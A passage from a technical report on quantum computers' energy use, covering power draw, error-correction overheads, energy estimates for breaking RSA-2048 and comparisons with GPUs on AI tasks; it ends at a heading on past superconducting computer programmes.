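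Carrasco-Codina, Escofet and colleagues (2026), in *Energy efficiency of quantum computers*, base their method on this steady draw. They add up the power of every component, treat the total P as constant, and define efficiency as the number of times the machine can run an algorithm per joule. If one run takes a time t, that is

1/(tP)

A program that takes twice as long therefore uses twice as much electricity, regardless of how many gates it contains. The machine draws as much power while waiting for a result from a conventional computer or being calibrated as it does while computing. A full recalibration of the Leibniz machine takes 100 minutes, so daily recalibration would use 7% of its electricity.

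Switching the machine off between jobs wouldn't help, so operators leave such machines running. After a cooling failure, the Leibniz processor warms above 1 K within about two minutes and then needs a full calibration. If it warms up completely, the refrigerator takes two to five days to cool it again, and the machine draws the most power during this time. A machine drawing a steady 26 kilowatts uses 228 megawatt-hours of electricity a year.

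Cooling uses about 80% of the power of a superconducting machine without error correction, according to a May 2026 preprint that Physics Today reports. Parker and Vermeer's breakdown puts the share at 87% or 88% for Sycamore. Machines that don't need a dilution refrigerator also have a large fixed load. *Energetics of Rydberg-atom Quantum Computing* (2026) counts the lasers that hold atoms in place as part of the baseline, the power a machine needs just to stay ready.

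Cooling's share of the power will probably fall as machines grow. Raja Yehia, who co-wrote the preprint, told Physics Today that control electronics may draw the most power once machines have thousands or millions of qubits. The refrigerator draws the same power until it is full, but each added qubit needs more control signals. Sycamore's electronics used 57 watts per qubit. At that rate, the electronics for a million qubits would draw 57 megawatts.

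### Why a useful machine needs so many qubits

The most carefully studied large job for a quantum computer is breaking RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption. This requires finding the prime factors of a 2,048-bit number, which Shor's quantum algorithm could do much faster than any known conventional method. The job's energy use is also the easiest to estimate, because researchers have published many estimates of the qubits and time it needs.

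A 2021 design by Gidney and Ekerå needs about 3 billion Toffoli gates, which act on three qubits. In small demonstrations, the best physical qubits make an error about once in every 100 to 1,000 two-qubit gates. The computation would fail almost immediately unless error correction made its logical qubits billions of times more reliable than the physical ones.

The standard method is the surface code, which stores one logical qubit in a grid of d² data qubits, checked by d² − 1 ancillas. The number d is called the code distance. If each physical operation fails with probability p, the chance of a logical error in one round of checks is roughly

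p<sub>L</sub> ≈ 0.1 × (p/p<sub>th</sub>)<sup>(d+1)/2</sup>

where p<sub>th</sub>, the threshold, is about 1%. Above the threshold, adding qubits makes errors more frequent. Below it, each increase in d helps, and it helps more when the physical qubits are better. With p at 0.1%, raising d by 2 makes logical errors ten times rarer. A distance of 25 then gives one error in 10¹⁴ rounds, at a cost of 2 × 25² − 1 = 1,249 physical qubits for each logical one. With p at 0.01%, a distance of 13 gives an even lower error rate and takes only 337.

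Many of the logical qubits do not hold data. The surface code can't perform every gate directly, so the machine must prepare special qubits called magic states and use one up for each gate the code can't perform. It also needs spare logical qubits as room for distant ones to interact. In Santos and colleagues' layout, a million physical qubits at distance 25 make 800 logical qubits, of which 308 hold the program's data. At distance 13, the same million make 2,967, of which 1,365 hold data.

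Gidney (2025) estimates in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* that fewer than a million physical qubits could break RSA-2048 in less than a week. The design has 1,399 logical qubits, which means fewer than 715 physical qubits for each one on average. A million physical qubits is therefore a reasonable size for a useful machine with a surface code, but other codes may need far fewer. Science News' *Just 10,000 quantum bits might crack internet encryption schemes* reports a scheme for atomic qubits that fits many more logical qubits into the same hardware.

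Error correction also needs a conventional computer, called a decoder, to work out from each round of checks which errors occurred. A million spin qubits would produce 33 gigabits of check results a second if a round took 15 microseconds. A million superconducting qubits, which can finish a round in about 1 microsecond, would produce 500 gigabits a second. If the decoder falls behind, the program has to wait while the refrigerator keeps running.

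Santos and colleagues estimate that decoding for a million qubits would take around 100 kilowatts on ordinary server processors. Specialised chips should need much less. *Estimating The Energy Consumption of Quantum Computing from A Full System Aspect* (Niu, Kilic and colleagues, 2026) reports decoder designs that use 2.5 or 30 watts per logical qubit at distance 32, depending on the decoding method. Even at that distance, decoding for 800 logical qubits would take only 2 to 24 kilowatts.

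### Projections and their assumptions

Parker and Vermeer, of the American research organisation RAND, based their estimate on a refrigerator that draws 26 kilowatts, like Sycamore's, and holds 4,158 qubits, the number IBM then planned for each module of its System Two. That is 6.25 watts per qubit. Gidney and Ekerå's 2021 design needs 20 million qubits for 7.1 hours, so it would draw 125 megawatts and use 890 megawatt-hours, which would have cost about $64,000 at 2022 industrial prices.

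They call this estimate extremely rough and say it could be too high or too low. Two of its assumptions look optimistic. Sycamore's 26 kilowatts included 3 kilowatts of electronics for 53 qubits. The estimate spreads the same 3 kilowatts over 4,158 qubits, which leaves 0.7 watts for each, about 80 times less than Sycamore used. The refrigerator is also too small. The System Two in Japan has nine pulse tubes for just over 1,000 qubits, and its compressors alone need 90 to 135 watts per qubit.

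Parker and Vermeer also left out decoding, which they thought might add significantly to the total, but Niu and colleagues' figures suggest that it wouldn't. Twenty million physical qubits at code distance 25 make about 16,000 logical qubits. At 30 watts per logical qubit, decoding would draw about 0.5 megawatts, less than half a percent of Parker and Vermeer's 125 megawatts. Their estimate could instead be too high, because a large helium plant would be far more efficient than pulse tubes.

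In a 2026 estimate from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, McCollum and colleagues give a range of 1 to 10 watts per qubit, or 1 to 10 megawatts for a million qubits. They take that range from Parker and Vermeer, so it does not independently confirm Parker and Vermeer's estimate. They add that several such machines at one site could draw tens to hundreds of megawatts, as much as an AI data centre draws today.

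The heat from control circuits provides an independent check. Kawabata assumes that CMOS controllers at 4 K would dissipate 5 milliwatts per qubit and calls this optimistic. The controllers for a million qubits would then release 5 kilowatts at 4 K. Removing that heat would take 1.2 megawatts with a plant as efficient as CERN's (S = 230), or 25 megawatts with the best pulse tubes (S = 5,000). That is 1.2 to 25 watts per qubit for the controllers alone. A typical dilution refrigerator has 2 to 3 watts of cooling at 4 K, enough for the controllers of 400 to 600 qubits, so a million qubits would need about 2,000 refrigerators. Cold Facts, a cryogenics magazine, similarly expects that a quantum data centre could need hundreds to thousands of refrigerators.

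Niu and colleagues give 0.1 to 1 megawatt for cooling a million-qubit machine, which is lower than most of these figures, and cite a 2022 paper by Martin and colleagues. But Parker and Vermeer, who used the same paper, report that Martin and colleagues thought the absolute amount of power impossible to determine, so they estimated only how it would be divided between cooling and electronics.

The lowest detailed estimate is for a spin-qubit design by Santos and colleagues, which would draw about 100 kilowatts for a million qubits, or 0.1 watts each. Each qubit has three electrodes, and each electrode needs a fast signal from an instrument that uses 5 watts per output. With a separate output for every electrode, the instruments would draw 15 megawatts. The design therefore puts switches called demultiplexers inside the refrigerator. Each one connects a single output to 500 electrodes in turn,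 and a small capacitor holds each electrode's voltage until its next turn. This cuts the instruments' power to about 30 kilowatts. A round of error correction takes 25 microseconds instead of 15, so programs run longer, but the power falls by a much larger factor than the running time rises.

The result depends on several favourable assumptions. The physical error rate is 0.01%, a tenth of what most RSA-2048 estimates assume. The steady voltage supplies must be shared, because three million separate outputs at 0.4 watts each would draw 1.2 megawatts. All million qubits sit in one refrigerator at about 1 K, where the electronics would give off about 700 milliwatts, the refrigerator's entire cooling capacity at that temperature. That is 0.7 microwatts per qubit, about 7,000 times less than Kawabata allows for superconducting qubits. The refrigerator's assumed draw of 5 to 10 kilowatts is also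 low, but one that drew 45 kilowatts would add only about 40 to the total.

The table puts these figures on the same basis. The System Two row gives the power a million qubits would draw if engineers simply built more of today's platforms.

| Basis of the estimate | Watts per physical qubit | Power for a million qubits |
|---|---|---|
| System Two platform, compressors only | 90–135 | 90–135 MW |
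| Spin qubits, separate control outputs | 15 | 15 MW |
| Cold CMOS control, Kawabata's heat figure | 1.2–25 | 1.2–25 MW |
| Parker and Vermeer | 6.25 | 6.25 MW |
| McCollum and colleagues | 1–10 | 1–10 MW |
| Niu and colleagues, cooling only | 0.1–1 | 0.1–1 MW |
| Spin qubits, shared control outputs | 0.1 | 0.1 MW |

Olivier Ezratty, a quantum engineer, projected the power use of six companies' planned machines, each scaled up to 4,000 logical qubits. According to Physics Today, his projections range from under 1 megawatt to over 100 megawatts, or from less than 250 watts to more than 25 kilowatts per logical qubit. At distance 25, Parker and Vermeer's rate comes to 7.8 kilowatts per logical qubit, which is within that range. Santos and colleagues' machine would use about 325 watts for each logical qubit that holds data, near the bottom of the range. Ezratty presented his projections as rough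 illustrations, and most manufacturers don't publish the power figures needed for better ones.

### Fewer qubits, longer runs

Since Parker and Vermeer made their estimate, researchers have cut the number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 from 20 million to under a million, and in some designs to about 20,000. Energy use has not always also fallen, because a smaller machine usually has to run for longer. The energy used depends on the number of qubits multiplied by the run time. At 6.25 watts per qubit, one qubit uses 0.15 kilowatt-hours a day, so a run that takes a million qubit-days uses 150 megawatt-hours.

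Several designs published in 2026 call for machines of different sizes. *The Pinnacle Architecture* uses a denser code than the surface code. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* reduces the number of Toffoli gates. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* uses superconducting circuits called cat qubits, in which one of the two main kinds of error is very rare. The table applies Parker and Vermeer's figure of 6.25 watts per qubit to all of them.

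| Design | Physical qubits | Run time | Power | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2021 | 20 million | 7.1 hours | 125 MW | 890 MWh |
| Gidney, 2025 | 1 million | 5 days | 6.3 MW | 750 MWh |
| Shared Lookups | 1 million | 2.66 days | 6.3 MW | 400 MWh |
| Shared Lookups | 3.18 million | 16.2 hours | 20 MW | 320 MWh |
| Pinnacle | 100,000 | 1 month | 0.6 MW | 450 MWh |
| Pinnacle | 400,000 | 1 day | 2.5 MW | 60 MWh |
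| Pinnacle | 1 million | 8 hours | 6.3 MW | 50 MWh |
| Cat qubits | 21,188 | 8 days | 0.13 MW | 25 MWh |
| Cat qubits | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 0.14 MW | 11 MWh |
| Cat qubits | 610,530 | 1 hour | 3.8 MW | 4 MWh |

Gidney's 2025 design needs a twentieth of the qubits of the 2021 design but saves only about 16% of the energy. The five-day run time comes from the Pinnacle paper. Shared Lookups instead uses 3.10 days for the earlier method, which would reduce the energy to 465 megawatt-hours, still more than half of the original figure.

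In each of the three newer designs, the smallest machine uses the most energy. Pinnacle's 100,000-qubit version draws a tenth of the power of its million-qubit version but runs about 90 times as long, so it uses about nine times as much energy. A small machine would be easier to build and to connect to the grid, but each run would cost more in electricity. Its refrigerator would also be smaller and therefore less efficient, so it would probably draw more than 6.25 watts per qubit.

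Slower qubits show the same trade-off. For trapped ions that take a millisecond per round of error correction, Pinnacle's estimates are a million qubits for almost three months, 2.7 million for a month or 12 million for a week. All three come to between 80 and 90 million qubit-days. For an ion machine to use no more energy than Gidney's superconducting design, it would have to draw less than about 0.4 watts per ion, including lasers and control. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) gives a shortest run time of 40.5 days. If all half a million atoms were in use throughout, that would be 20 million qubit-days, four times as many as Gidney's design needs.

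The cat-qubit designs save the most energy because they use few qubits and finish quickly, but they depend on hardware better than today's. If the rare kind of error happened about once an hour, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits for at least 3.14 days and would use 21 megawatt-hours instead of 11. The power per qubit matters even more. At the 90 to 135 watts per qubit of the System Two platform, the 22,593-qubit machine would use 150 to 230 megawatt-hours.

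The number of qubits can be a misleading guide to energy use. In a model described in Physics Today, researchers let superconducting qubits run slightly warmer and used more error correction to offset the extra noise. In some cases the resulting computer was larger but used less energy at the same accuracy.

These calculations also leave out the energy used to prepare the program. Parker and Vermeer cite an estimate that optimising the circuit for Shor's algorithm could take a gigawatt-hour of conventional computing, more than any run in the table. An attacker would need to do this only once and could then use the same circuit to break many keys.

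### The trouble with energy per gate

Some researchers estimate a quantum computer's energy use by assigning each gate a fixed amount of energy and multiplying by the number of gates. This method works for a conventional chip, which uses energy mainly when it switches, but it can be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more for a machine that draws nearly constant power.

Niu and colleagues did this for a physics simulation on 100 qubits of an IBM processor. They took a published figure of 0.18 joules for each two-qubit gate, cooling included. To reduce the effect of noise without error correction, they ran each circuit at three noise levels in ten randomised versions, with 100,000 repetitions. The circuits had 147,900 gates in total, so the energy came to

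147,900 × 100,000 × 0.18 ≈ 2.66 × 10⁹ joules

or about 740 kilowatt-hours. The processor ran for 16 minutes and 31 seconds, which implies an average power of 2.7 megawatts. But the same paper states that a superconducting computer's dilution refrigerator draws 10 to 25 kilowatts. At that power, 16.5 minutes of refrigeration uses 3 to 7 kilowatt-hours, between 107 and 270 times less. Adding Sycamore's 3 kilowatts of electronics would hardly change the result.

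The figure of 0.18 joules per gate would be right for a 25-kilowatt machine that finished one gate every 7.2 microseconds, or about 140,000 a second. Niu and colleagues' simulation ran about 15 million a second, because a quantum processor can apply gates to many pairs of qubits at once. All of those gates share the same refrigerator, so at 25 kilowatts each gate's share of the electricity was about 1.7 millijoules.

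Even a corrected energy per gate wouldn't predict how much energy a different program would use. If the processor ran all 30 versions of the circuit 100,000 times, each repetition took about 330 microseconds. Mansfield and colleagues assume that the qubits on their machine need 300 microseconds to settle back to 0 before each repetition, and that this wait takes up most of the time. If IBM's processor waited about as long, removing half the gates would have saved very little electricity, but resetting the qubits faster could have saved most of the electricity used.

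## Whether quantum computers could run AI tasks on less energy

One gate on an error-corrected quantum computer would use trillions of times as much electricity as one operation on a GPU. A quantum computer can therefore save energy only on tasks where its algorithm needs far fewer steps than a conventional one. Such algorithms exist for breaking encryption and simulating quantum physics. The case for AI is much weaker, because AI tasks start from huge amounts of ordinary data, which quantum computers load slowly.

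### One gate against one operation

A quantum computer's energy per gate is its power divided by the number of gates it completes each second. Suppose a machine draws 100 kilowatts, the lowest of the projections for a million physical qubits, and completes 10,000 logical gates a second, one after another. Each gate would use 10 joules. The assumed speed is between those of two types of qubit. If a logical gate takes 25 rounds of error correction, the spin qubits modelled by Santos and colleagues would complete 1,600 gates a second and superconducting qubits about 40,000.

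A Rubin GPU uses 40 femtojoules for a 4-bit operation, which is 250 trillion times less than ten joules. Ten joules is also about six times the energy the GPU's memory uses to deliver every weight of a model with 100 billion 4-bit weights.

Suppose a task takes N operations on the GPU but only √N gates on the quantum computer, which is called a quadratic speed-up. The two machines use the same energy when

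10 × √N = 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ × N

which gives √N = 2.5 × 10¹⁴. The quantum computer would need about 800 years to run that many gates. The table gives the break-even point for this and two stronger speed-ups. In the cubic case the GPU needs n³ operations and the quantum computer n gates. In the exponential case the GPU needs 2ⁿ operations and the quantum computer n³ gates.

| Speed-up | GPU operations at break-even | Quantum gates | Quantum running time | Energy used by each machine |
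|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 6 × 10²⁸ | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ | 800 years | 700 GWh |
| Cubic | 4 × 10²¹ | 1.6 × 10⁷ | 26 minutes | 44 kWh |
| Exponential | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 290,000 | 29 seconds | 0.8 kWh |

With an exponential speed-up, the quantum computer breaks even with the GPU on energy at n = 66, and its advantage then grows very quickly. Raising n by ten multiplies the GPU's energy use by about 1,000 and the quantum computer's by 1.5.

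The break-even time for a quadratic speedup depends on how fast the quantum computer runs. If it ran ten times as fast on the same power, the break-even time would fall a hundredfold, to eight years. Running 100 gates at once would shorten it even more, but a real search has to evaluate something at each step. If each evaluation took 10,000 gates on the quantum computer and 10,000 operations on the conventional one, a quantum computer that ran 100 gates at once would again need about 800 years to break even.

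The quantum computer draws 50 times as much power as the GPU, so at every break-even point in the table, the GPU takes 50 times as long. The quantum computer would therefore become faster than a single GPU well before it saved any energy.

### Saving energy before saving time

Four modelling studies found cases where a quantum computer uses less energy than a conventional one despite being slower. Energy is power multiplied by time, so this can happen only if the quantum computer draws less power than the conventional one. In all four studies, the conventional computer is a supercomputer.

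| Study | Task | Quantum uses less energy from | Quantum is faster from | Main favourable assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellous-Asiani and colleagues | Breaking an RSA key | Already does at 830 bits | Already is at 830 bits | Perfect refrigerators, very long-lived qubits |
| Soret and colleagues | Boson sampling | 15 effective photons | 18 effective photons | Better optical parts than today's |
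| Ramos and colleagues | Fourier transform | 26–28 logical qubits | 34–44 logical qubits | Perfect refrigerators, no control electronics, free input |
| Santos and colleagues | Fourier transform | 45 qubits | 57 qubits | No error correction, free input |

Fellous-Asiani and colleagues compared the energy that quantum and ordinary computers need to break an 830-bit RSA key. Researchers had already done this on ordinary processors, using roughly a terajoule and the equivalent of one processor core running for about 2,700 years. The modelled quantum computer would take 16 minutes at 2.9 megawatts, using 2.7 gigajoules, or about 370 times less energy.

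The model assumes refrigerators that run at the Carnot limit and qubits that last 50 milliseconds, about 100 times longer than the best of that type at the time. The refrigerator assumption has a limited effect because about two-thirds of the power goes to electronics at room temperature. Refrigerators at a tenth of Carnot efficiency would raise the total about fourfold and still leave a saving of about 90 times. In the main case, the quantum computer is also far faster than a supercomputer, which would need eight or nine days. The quantum computer saved energy before it saved time only with the most optimistic settings, in which the control electronics gave off 10,000 times less heat.

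The second task, boson sampling, is a test that researchers designed to be easy for a quantum device and hard for a conventional computer. The device sends single photons through a large network of optical channels and records which detectors they reach. The work a conventional computer must do to simulate this about doubles with each extra photon. Soret, Dridi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Energetic Advantage before Computational Advantage in Boson Sampling*, modelled a device of the kind their company, Quandela, builds. They measured difficulty in effective photons, the number of perfect photons that would be as hard to simulate as the real, imperfect ones.

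The smallest device that would save energy uses 24 photons and 51 channels. It would draw 3.8 kilowatts in all, with about 1.4 kilowatts for each of two small refrigerators and another kilowatt for lasers and electronics. It would produce a sample every 12 nanoseconds, using about 46 microjoules each time. The supercomputer module it is compared with draws about 62 kilowatts, or 16 times as much. Since the conventional computer's work doubles with each added photon, this difference in power should let the quantum device save energy at roughly four fewer photons than it needs to be faster. The calculated thresholds are three photons apart. Nobody has built the device yet. It would have to deliver 60% of its photons to the detectors, and the best current parts would deliver 54%.

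### Two Fourier transforms that do different jobs

The other two studies use the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. On a conventional computer, the standard method is the fast Fourier transform, which takes on the order of N log N operations for N numbers. A quantum computer represents the N numbers as amplitudes, the values that describe the state of its qubits. Since q qubits have 2^q amplitudes, 45 qubits can represent 35 trillion numbers. The quantum version of the transform needs about q² gates.

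Santos and colleagues first modelled this without error correction. Their machine draws about 10 kilowatts and runs a million physical gates a second, so each gate uses 10 millijoules. That is about a billion times what KAIROS, the most energy-efficient supercomputer in their comparison, uses for one operation on 64-bit numbers. (A Rubin GPU's 4-bit operations use about 340 times less energy than those on KAIROS.) They assumed 1,024 runs of the quantum circuit and found that the two methods use equal energy at about 45 qubits, roughly 21 kilojoules (6 watt-hours) each.

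The speed comparison uses a different machine, El Capitan, the fastest supercomputer, which performs one operation in about a trillionth of the time a quantum gate takes. That puts the speed threshold at 57 qubits. El Capitan draws hundreds of times as much power as KAIROS. If the speed comparison also used KAIROS, the same formula would put the threshold at about 47 qubits, so most of the gap between the energy and speed thresholds comes from the choice of supercomputer.

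Error correction raises both thresholds considerably. Santos and colleagues estimate that an error-corrected version needs about 16,500 logical gates for each logical qubit, mostly because each precise rotation takes 200 to 250 simpler gates. If each gate took 25 rounds of error correction at 25 microseconds a round, their 100-kilowatt machine would match a conventional computer's energy use at about 66 logical qubits instead of 45. A conventional data set of that size, with 2⁶⁶ numbers at 16 bytes each, would fill more than a zettabyte (10²¹ bytes).

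Ramos, Pezzutto and Omar (2026), in *Unveiling Energetic Advantage in Superconducting Cat-Qubits Quantum Computation*, put the energy threshold much lower, at 26 to 28 logical qubits, with error correction included. They modelled a design by the French company Alice & Bob in which a CNOT gate, a basic operation on two qubits, uses only 30,000 times as much energy as an operation on KAIROS. But they assumed perfect refrigerators, left out the control electronics and counted a single run. At 26 qubits the conventional transform uses only about 0.12 joules, as much as a Rubin GPU uses in 60 microseconds. When they used power figures for real refrigerators and electronics, energy savings still came before time savings.

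Both studies leave out the time and energy needed to load the numbers into the quantum computer. If each of the 35 trillion numbers took one gate to load on Santos and colleagues' first machine, loading them all once would take 407 days and 98 megawatt-hours. The conventional computer does the whole transform on 6 watt-hours. Ramos and colleagues cite a faster loading scheme, whose running time grows roughly with the square root of the amount of data. Even at one microsecond a step, loading would take more than four minutes and about 130 times as much energy as the conventional transform. The machine would have to reload the data for each of the 1,024 runs, because measuring the qubits destroys their state.

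The outputs also differ, since the conventional method calculates all 35 trillion results, while 1,024 quantum runs of 45 bits each produce about 46,000 bits. Santos and colleagues say that the two tasks are not equivalent and that the conventional transform is only a benchmark. The objection about loading does not apply to Shor's algorithm, which uses the quantum transform as a step, because the computer generates the amplitudes itself from one short number. The algorithm's answer is also short.

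### Getting data in and answers out

A language model with 100 billion weights has no such short description. Loading its weights at one gate each on the machine that runs 10,000 gates per second would take 116 days and 280 megawatt-hours, while fetching them all from a GPU's memory takes about 1.6 joules.

Many quantum algorithms for AI avoid this problem in theory by assuming a quantum random-access memory, or QRAM. Ordinary memory takes one address and returns the number stored there, while a QRAM would take a combination of many addresses and return the matching combination of data in one step. The usual design needs about as many quantum switches as there are stored items. If a memory had 100 billion switches, each a logical qubit made of 1,249 physical qubits, and each physical qubit used 0.1 watts, it would draw 12 terawatts, several times the world's average electricity use. Some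 designs may work with less error correction. But Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) note in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* that the conventional processors needed to run a QRAM could often solve the original problem themselves.

Reading the answer is also slow. Measuring n qubits yields at most n ordinary bits, however many amplitudes their state contains. Some algorithms solve a huge set of equations by preparing a state whose amplitudes are the solution, but listing the whole solution takes so many runs that the speed-up is lost. A speed-up could remain for tasks where the user wants one short fact about a large data set, such as an average or a yes-or-no label. Even an average takes about 10,000 runs to estimate to within 1%, unless the machine uses a longer circuit that needs fewer runs.

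Some of the best-known quantum algorithms for AI lost their exponential speed-up when researchers found faster conventional algorithms. The quantum algorithm for recommendation systems, which predict what a customer will like, assumed that the data was already in a structure from which a quantum computer could quickly prepare the right state. Ewin Tang showed that the same structure lets an ordinary computer quickly sample entries at random, favouring the most important ones, and that a modest sample is enough to make similar recommendations. This reduced the quantum algorithm's speed-up from exponential to polynomial, a result researchers call dequantization. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Quantum Deep Learning* that, more generally, an apparent quantum advantage can vanish once the conventional computer gets comparable access to the data.

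The list of known quantum speed-ups can also grow. In November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum algorithm that one of its AI models had found for certain lattice problems. These problems matter for encryption and, like factoring, have short inputs.

Another approach avoids large data sets by using a small quantum circuit as a layer of a neural network. The angles of the circuit's gates act as weights, and a conventional computer adjusts them during training. Ji and colleagues describe a trade-off. Circuits rich enough to represent useful patterns are often almost impossible to train, because changing any one angle hardly affects the result. The ones that train well are usually shallow or regular enough for an ordinary computer to simulate.

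### Fine-tuning a language model

IonQ, an American company that makes trapped-ion quantum computers, has tested this approach on a language task. In *Quantum Large Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Kim, Mei and colleagues, 2025), a conventional model with about 110 million parameters turns a sentence from a film review into 768 numbers. A small conventional stage condenses these into one number per qubit, which the quantum circuit uses as a rotation angle. Measuring one qubit many times then classifies the review as positive or negative. Training adjusts only the stages after the large model.

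Kim and colleagues calculated the energy that the quantum circuit would use to classify a review, assuming 300 watts per qubit and 8,000 repetitions, and compared it with the energy an H100 GPU would use to simulate the same circuit. The simulation keeps track of every amplitude, so its work doubles with each added qubit. Using specifications rather than measurements, they estimated that the quantum circuit would use less energy than the simulation above 46 qubits. A GPU ten times as efficient would raise that threshold by only about three qubits.

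The choice of method matters far more. Simulating 46 qubits means storing 70 trillion amplitudes, which would fill the memory of about 14,000 H100s. Someone who wants to know whether a review is positive has no reason to do this, because much simpler methods give nearly the same accuracy. Kim and colleagues' own results include several of them:

| Final stage | Qubits | Parameters | Best accuracy |
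|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | – | 769 | 89.06% |
| Neural network, no hidden layer | – | 1,538 | 91.05% |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | – | 148,034 | 91.44% |
| Quantum circuit, simulated, one encoder | 18 | 633 | 91.75% |
| Quantum circuit, simulated, two encoders | 14 | 886 | 92.70% |

Logistic regression multiplies each of the 768 numbers by a weight and adds up the results, which takes about 30 nanojoules at the H100's peak efficiency for 64-bit arithmetic. The largest neural network in the table takes about 6 microjoules at the same efficiency. The simulated quantum circuit is 1.3 percentage points more accurate than that network. This gain may be real, but an ordinary computer can achieve it too, because simulating the circuit's 14 qubits takes only 16,384 amplitudes.

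The quantum stage also replaces very little of the work. The language model does roughly 100,000 times as many operations for each word fragment as logistic regression does for the whole review, so total energy use would hardly change even if the final stage used none.

### Metering the quantum processor

A year later, IonQ and the Swiss centre QuantumBasel measured a quantum computer's energy use directly. In *Measuring Accuracy and Energy-to-Solution of Quantum Fine-Tuning of Foundational AI Models*, Knitter, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran similar circuits on IonQ's 36-qubit Forte Enterprise and logged its power draw once a second. They tested ten circuit sizes, from 10 to 28 qubits, on data from 25 reviews. Each review took 600 repetitions, split among 25 versions of the circuit that assigned its qubits to different ions, so that errors specific to one ion would average out. For comparison,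 they simulated the circuits on an L4, a small NVIDIA GPU, in a Google data centre. They estimated the GPU's energy use with a software tool and added the data centre's overhead.

The quantum computer drew nearly the same power whatever the size of the circuit, so its energy use rose with running time, roughly in proportion to the number of qubits. The GPU's energy use rose exponentially from 16 qubits up. The GPU still used less energy on circuits of up to 28 qubits, the largest tested. If both trends continued, the quantum computer would use less energy above about 34 qubits.

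Knitter and colleagues acknowledge that full simulation is in a sense a "worst case" for the conventional computer, and that it can simulate these particular circuits efficiently by representing the qubits as a chain of small matrices (a matrix product state). The required size of the matrices depends on how strongly the circuit links the qubits. Because their circuits have a fixed depth, the work grows only in proportion to the number of qubits, as it does on the quantum computer. Using this method would remove the exponential growth that produced the 34-qubit crossover. They expect the quantum computer to use less energy than this method for somewhat deeper circuits, where the conventional work would grow as the fourth power of the number of qubits, but they did not test this.

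The runs that measured energy used random weights, and their results were discarded. A separate accuracy test needed more repetitions as circuits grew and noise built up, from 500 at 10 qubits to 20,000 at 18. Knitter and colleagues give rough figures of 5 kilowatts for the machine, 0.9 milliseconds for each two-qubit gate and 1.5 milliseconds of overhead per repetition. At those figures, classifying one review with 18 qubits and 63 two-qubit gates would take about 20 minutes and 1.6 kilowatt-hours, before counting the single-qubit gates. That is about 200 trillion times the energy logistic regression would use on an H100 at peak efficiency.

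For that energy, the quantum computer classified 90.8% of 250 reviews correctly, or 91.2% after a filter that discounts results seen in only a few versions of the circuit. Knitter and colleagues tuned the filter on the same reviews, so they treat the higher figure as an upper bound. They report that in a noise-free simulation, their best model made 24% fewer errors than the best conventional one. On the quantum computer, the reduction was 16% with the filter and 12% without it. With only 250 reviews, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.8 points, slightly more than the lead over the best conventional method in the comparison. The comparison also leaves out the small neural networks from the 2025 study, which scored 91.05% to 91.44% on a larger set of reviews.

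### Learning from data without storing it

Zhao and colleagues at Google, two American universities and the start-up Oratomic proved that a quantum computer can process ordinary data with exponentially less memory than a conventional computer, without a QRAM. In their setting, the computer receives examples one at a time and discards each after processing it. They showed that a quantum computer can learn to classify items with D features using a number of qubits that grows only as a power of log D. Any conventional computer that uses the same number of examples needs memory that grows almost in proportion to D. They proved similar results for solving linear equations and for finding the main direction of variation in a data set.

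Quantum oracle sketching encodes the data's pattern in the qubits through many small rotations. In the simplest case, the data describe a function f that gives 0 or 1 for each of N possible inputs. Whenever an example shows that f(x) = 1, the computer rotates the phase of the part of its state labelled x by πN/M, where M is the total number of examples. Each x comes up about M/N times, so if f(x) = 1, its phase rotates by about π in total, which reverses its sign. The signs then encode the whole function without the computer ever storing a list of its values.

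Doing this once with an error of ε takes on the order of N/ε examples. If the algorithm has to consult the data Q times, each use must be Q times as accurate, so the total becomes

M ≈ NQ²/ε

Zhao and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this scaling. They also found an efficient way to read out the result, producing a small conventional model that can label new items without using the quantum computer again.

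The proof doesn't depend on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard, and it holds even if the conventional computer has unlimited time. But it relies on specially constructed data sets to show that small conventional memories fail. To see whether the advantage appears in practice, Zhao and colleagues calculated how much memory different methods would need on film reviews and on measurements of gene activity in blood cells. The quantum method needed fewer than 60 logical qubits. Conventional methods that also discard each example needed about 10,000 times as many stored numbers, and methods that keep the data needed about a million times as many.

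Storing 60 million numbers (a million times 60) at four bytes each takes 240 megabytes, a small fraction of a phone's memory. The saving in memory is real, but running that much memory takes almost no energy.

The quantum computer has to go through all the data, so its running time grows at least in proportion to the size of the data set, N. Zhao and colleagues say that a conventional computer with enough memory has a comparable running time, and may be faster in practice because its gates are faster. If both machines need about N steps, a larger data set doesn't reduce the quantum computer's energy disadvantage, because each of its steps uses far more energy however large the data set is.

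Suppose the quantum computer draws only 10 kilowatts and processes 60 million examples at one logical gate each. At 10,000 gates a second, a single pass takes 100 minutes and uses 17 kilowatt-hours. By comparison, reading 240 megabytes from a GPU's memory uses about 8 millijoules. If the algorithm accessed the data ten times and a 1% error were acceptable, the formula would require 10,000 times as many examples, and the quantum computer would run for nearly two years. Zhao and colleagues think that running many of the operations in parallel could greatly shorten the run.

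The result could matter more for energy where data change or arrive too fast to keep. Zhao and colleagues proved that if the underlying data keep changing while the pattern to be learned stays the same, a conventional computer with too little memory needs vastly more examples than the quantum one. They suggest large scientific experiments as a possible use. A small quantum computer might learn the pattern in a few runs, whereas a conventional one would have to store all the data or repeat the experiment many times. Most of the energy saved would then come from running the experiment fewer times. AI developers, by contrast, usually keep their training data on disks and flash memory, which hold it without power, and can reread it as often as they like.

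## Past superconducting computer programmes and present company plans

Since the 1960s, American companies and government agencies have repeatedly tried or planned to build a large superconducting computer, but none has yet produced one. Later work solved some of the physical problems they met, but superconducting computers still lack dense memory. Silicon chips also kept improving during these efforts, and today's companies face the same competition. Snowcap Compute, an American start-up, estimated in mid-2025 that its chips would have a 25-fold advantage in efficiency. If conventional chips keep improving at their recent rate, that advantage will shrink to between sixfold and eightfold by mid-2030.

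### IBM's Josephson computer

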